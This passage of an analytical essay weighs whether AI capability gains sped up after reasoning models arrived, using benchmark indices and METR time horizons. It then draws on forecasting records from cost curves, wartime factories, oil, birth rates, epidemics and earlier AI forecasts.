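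Progress may therefore have begun to speed up before reasoning models came out. The score for GPT-4's March 2023 version may also be too high. Its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored only 122. If the March version's true score was also 122, the average rate of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 8 points a year instead of 6.

Becker doubts that reinforcement learning sped up progress in general. He suspects that the tasks researchers use for testing have become more like the tasks developers use for training, because both groups want answers that a computer can check. The improvement on those tasks would be real, but a more representative sample of work would show slower progress. Some of METR's harder tasks may also favour AI because the agent can run a scoring program without limit while it works. The three measures on which progress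 sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which fits his explanation.

A shared measurement artefact could also produce the bend. Around 2024 researchers began to rely more on long problems in mathematics and programming, and METR's suite also ranges from questions that take seconds to projects that take hours. Long tasks can separate models more sharply. If a model's accuracy on each step improves from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task and by 25 on a ten-step task. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as models moved from short tasks to long ones. The ECI's slopes should correct for some of this, but METR fits a single curve to short and long tasks together.

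If this happened to both measures, their agreement would not be independent evidence of a real speed-up. WeirdML kept the same kind of task throughout and shows no bend, which is consistent with an artefact, but also with Becker's explanation and with the shortage of early data. The logistic curve alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Epoch AI also used one to build the WeirdML index.

Becker also says the apparent acceleration could be luck, because there were only about 20 effective data points and a few early or late releases could make a steady trend look bent. He adds that luck becomes less plausible as more models follow the faster trend.

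### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether the speed-up is an artefact by giving old and new models the same tasks, all of one kind but with a wide range of difficulty. A real speed-up should still appear in 2024, whereas an artefact should disappear or move when the mix of tasks changes. This is hard to do with existing benchmarks because old models fail nearly everything on the new ones and new models pass nearly everything on the old ones. Only a few tasks give useful scores for both groups.

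If reasoning models really improve faster in general, progress should also have sped up in skills that computers cannot easily check, such as legal judgement. It should have sped up much less there if tests have merely come to resemble training. Similar rates of progress across fields today would not show which explanation is right without results from before 2024 to compare them with.

A measure that doesn't use benchmarks would also help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed using it to track progress. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of 6.7, about as much uncertainty as choosing between seven equally likely tokens. A bend in this measure in 2024 would suggest that pre-training had improved faster. If there were no bend, that would count against pre-training as the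 explanation but not against reasoning, which developers add after the base model is finished. Perplexity also has no fixed relation to useful ability.

Scores from 2026 make luck a weaker explanation for the faster pace. By 1 September, 13 reasoning models had set records on the ECI. The record rose by just under 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at almost the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The faster pace continued, but it did not keep increasing as the hyperbolic curve would require.

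No model had beaten Fable 5's 162.5 by the end of August, when the trend line stood at about 165. Such gaps are common between releases. For a record model released in mid-November, Epoch AI's trend predicts about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. If progress had returned to 6 points a year in June, the record would have reached about 165 by then, which is inside the interval. A single new model's score could therefore easily fail to reveal a large slowdown. A fair check also requires scores calculated by the same method, since Epoch AI revised the index that month.

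More data points on the same index can't show whether its tasks represent other work. On 17 November Epoch AI reported a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Repeating the test with the same tasks and standard would show whether models are improving at that work as quickly as the index suggests.

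## How well limits and trends have been told apart in other technologies and in AI forecasts

AI trends are too recent to show how often forecasters mistake a temporary regularity for a lasting one or expect a limit that never arrives. Other technologies have longer records, and researchers have used them to test forecasting rules on data that had not been used to fit those rules.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

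Two well-known rules about costs often make the same prediction for different reasons. In its general form, Moore's law says that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on cumulative production x, the number of units ever made:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Unlike Moore's law, which depends only on time, Wright's law describes a regularity that is conditional on production. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

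Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law and Moore's law coincide when cumulative production, x, grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), then under Wright's law cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Suppose cumulative production grows 40% a year and cost falls 10% a year. Then w is about 0.31, and cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Both laws fit these data perfectly until production growth changes.

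Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the laws on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They tested each law by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data available by some past year and forecasting the years that followed. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted values of w were close to m/g, as Sahal's argument implies.

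Wright's law also had an advantage that it would lack in a real forecast. It predicts cost at a given level of production, so a forecaster would have to predict production first.

Nagy and colleagues also tried a rule that combined the date with cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. This problem is common when an input has grown steadily with time.

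The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of forecasting rule. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule's forecast was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between a forecast based on the date and one based on inputs is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

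### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain an extrapolated cost trend should be. In their simplest model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves the whole future path and not just one point. Someone who estimates the slope from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead should expect a mean squared error of

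(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, squared. The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope imperfectly. The square root gives the typical size of the error.

| Years ahead | Typical error, slope from 5 yearly changes | Typical error, slope from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
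| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Uncertainty about the slope causes most of the error when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back. METR's time-horizon record starts in 2019. If it behaved like these cost series, uncertainty about its slope would cause most of the error in forecasts for dates after about 2033, or after about 2028 for forecasts based only on the faster trend since 2024.

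Farmer and Lafond tested the model with over 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because unusually good years tended to follow one another, as did bad ones. After a correction for this, the errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the theory predicted, up to 20 years ahead. Some trends broke during the period, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

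Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, fell by a factor of 2.3 in an average year, but a typical year's change differed from that average by a factor of 2.3. By most estimates, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen even faster, and that trend may well be at least as erratic.

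The main advantage of Farmer and Lafond's method over expert judgement is that researchers can check its error bars. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. The price of solar modules had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

### Wartime factories

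Telling Moore's law apart from Wright's law requires data from a period when production did not grow exponentially. It also requires a change in production that falling costs did not cause, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

A simple model by William Nordhaus shows how badly this second problem can mislead. Suppose outside discoveries cut a product's cost by 10% a year, demand grows 10% a year for unrelated reasons, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%. Sales then grow about 20% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production would show cost falling 29% with each doubling of production, even though experience had contributed nothing.

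Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American arms production in the Second World War to get around both problems. Military needs determined demand, and output rose steeply before levelling off or falling. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. That alone does not favour either a law based on time or one based on experience, because time was passing and Ford was still gaining experience. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared how fast costs fell across products and periods in which cumulative production grew at different rates.

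| Wartime data | Share of cost fall due to the passage of time | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 33% | 67% |
| Unit cost of more than 500 military products | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the army | 54% | 46% |

The version published in 2022, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concludes that outside progress and experience mattered in roughly similar proportions. In the earlier example, if growth in cumulative production slowed from 40% to 10% a year, cost would keep falling 10% a year under Moore's law, reaching 35% of its starting level after ten years. Under Wright's law, it would fall only 2.9% a year and reach 74%. If outside progress and experience were each responsible for half, it would fall about 6.5% a year and reach 51%.

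An even split is a rough average, and the effect of experience varied greatly between products. Time and cumulative production were still fairly closely correlated during the war, and in the contract data neither effect was statistically significant once the main regression included both. "Experience" here could include research or new machinery that grew along with output, so the study can't show that practice on the production line caused the savings. It does show that a rule based only on time and a rule based only on experience can both be wrong.

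### Solar panels, birth rates, oil and aircraft

The cost studies test steady trends. Forecasts of when a trend will level off are harder to collect systematically, and the best-known ones failed.

Astral Codex Ten describes how official energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installations would level off, while installations kept growing at about the same rate. The forecasters already knew that solar modules had been getting cheaper for decades, and no shortage of sunlight or silicon was close. Much of the demand depended on subsidies that governments could withdraw, which justified forecasting a wide range of outcomes but not a levelling-off in any particular year.

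United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates made a similar mistake. They repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but it continued. The decline has to end because a birth rate cannot fall below zero, but demographers had no independent way to calculate at what level it would end. The declines in Colombia and Chile continued, while South Korea's may have ended in 2025. If it did, the projections were right that its rate would level off but wrong by many years about when.

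In 1956 the American oil geologist M. King Hubbert argued that oil production would follow a bell-shaped curve whose area equalled the total amount of recoverable oil. Estimates of that amount for the United States ranged from about 150 billion to 200 billion barrels, which put the peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production was growing so fast that the extra 50 billion barrels delayed the predicted peak by only about five years. US production peaked in 1970 and then mostly declined for almost four decades.

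Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and in 2018 American production passed its 1970 level. Hubbert had estimated how much oil producers could recover with methods foreseeable at the time, much as the 2022 estimate of training text counted only text that developers then considered good enough.

The airspeed record stopped rising. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for a successor. That is plausible, but to count it as a successful forecast, we would need to know how many engineers and economists made it in advance, and how many expected aircraft to keep getting faster.

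Of these forecasters, only Hubbert had an estimate of the limit that did not come from the trend. His estimate held for about fifty years, long enough to make the forecast very useful, until producers changed their technology.

### Turning points in epidemics

Astral Codex Ten also cites epidemics as a process that forecasters can predict because they understand it. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested this on Covid-19 in Spain and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, uninfected people go into confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p. If each case would infect R₀ other people without a lockdown, the lockdown eventually reduces that number to

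R₀ × p/(p + q)

Cases peak and decline if the reproduction number falls below 1, but if it stays above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues at a lower exponential rate until too few people are left to infect.

The two outcomes can be hard to tell apart in early data. In one simulation, Castro and colleagues set q at 6.2% a day and p at 0.7%. Cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and about every 31 days in the long run, so the curve bends but never peaks. If p were 0.3%, the lockdown would bring cases to a peak. A forecaster who sees the curve bending therefore needs to know how many people are leaving confinement, and a small error in that number can change whether the forecast shows a peak.

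Using data up to 29 March 2020, the researchers estimated a 26% chance that Spain's lockdown would produce a peak in cases at all. Cases peaked around 18 April, so even with a good model of the process, the researchers thought a peak less likely than not three weeks before it happened. The forecast was not necessarily bad, because events with a 26% chance do sometimes happen and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, after the data ended.

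Better data would not have solved the problem. The model still allowed widely different futures when the researchers fitted it to simulated data without errors. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Three weeks after the real peak, estimates of when the epidemic would end still spanned about three months.

A logistic curve would have hidden this uncertainty, because it always has a maximum and so cannot represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. The logistic fit to AI time horizons in 2026 also had a maximum built in.

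Turning points are much easier to recognise after they happen. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that its method could have detected the turning points of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak between five and ten days after they occurred. Chance also limits forecasts when there are few cases. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* calculates that, in a simple model of an outbreak that is dying out, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the average unless cases stop being infectious at more than 2.41 times the rate at which they infect others. This is true even if the forecaster knows both rates exactly.

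These numbers don't apply to AI trends, which don't spread by contagion. But AI forecasters probably face the same difficulty in telling a slowdown from a stop, since both can look the same at first on a plot of any growing quantity.

### The record of AI forecasts

Very few long-range AI forecasts have reached the dates they were made for. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The field also lacks independent tests of its most influential models.

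In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Large revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier survey's dates were too late, but it is too early to check either set of forecasts. Asking the same question in a different way can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year revision.

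Some short-range forecasts have been scored. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other kinds of questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other benchmarks, though the benchmarks are related and should not count as independent tests.

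*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made the opposite error. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted. They were grading their own work, and the predictions covered less than a year. Still, the two results make it hard to argue that AI forecasters are always too cautious or always too bold.

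Nagy and colleagues used the same data to compare cost forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on inputs, but nobody seems to have done this for AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves for extending a trend over time, none of which used compute or spending. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In 2025, the historical trend in time horizons did better than some forecasts based on growing inputs, but a year later progress was faster than the trend. The earlier "AI and Compute" trend failed almost immediately.

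Nobody can yet test whether Whitfill and colleagues' compute model forecasts better than METR's original trend line because, as in Sahal's problem, the two forecasts differ only once compute growth slows.

Reverse causation, which the wartime study avoided, is also a problem in AI. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, so compute and capability would rise together even if compute contributed less than it appears to. A large change in compute unrelated to AI progress would be a useful test. OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 had a suitable cause but was far too short.

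### Which trends entered the record

The statistical evidence comes from fewer independent trends than forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's thousands of hindcasts overlap, and the 53 series behind them come largely from the same database that Nagy and colleagues used. Of these technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil shock of 1973 raised the industry's costs. If they had continued to 1980, the sample might have contained many more broken trends.

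Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear power and crude oil. This makes sense for a study of how improving technologies behave. But a forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know whether the technology will keep improving, so forecasts made in practice may have larger errors than the published ones.

The time spans are also short. Most of the series had fewer than 25 years of data, and the hindcasts extended at most 20 years ahead. A rule that works over such periods could still fail for a technology that takes half a century to reach its limit.

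Famous cases are an even less representative sample. Astral Codex Ten chose the solar and birth-rate projections to illustrate premature predictions of a plateau, so they don't show how often such predictions are premature. Citing Hubbert's success is also selective, because in the same 1956 paper he expected world oil production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Actual production that year was more than twice as high and still rising.
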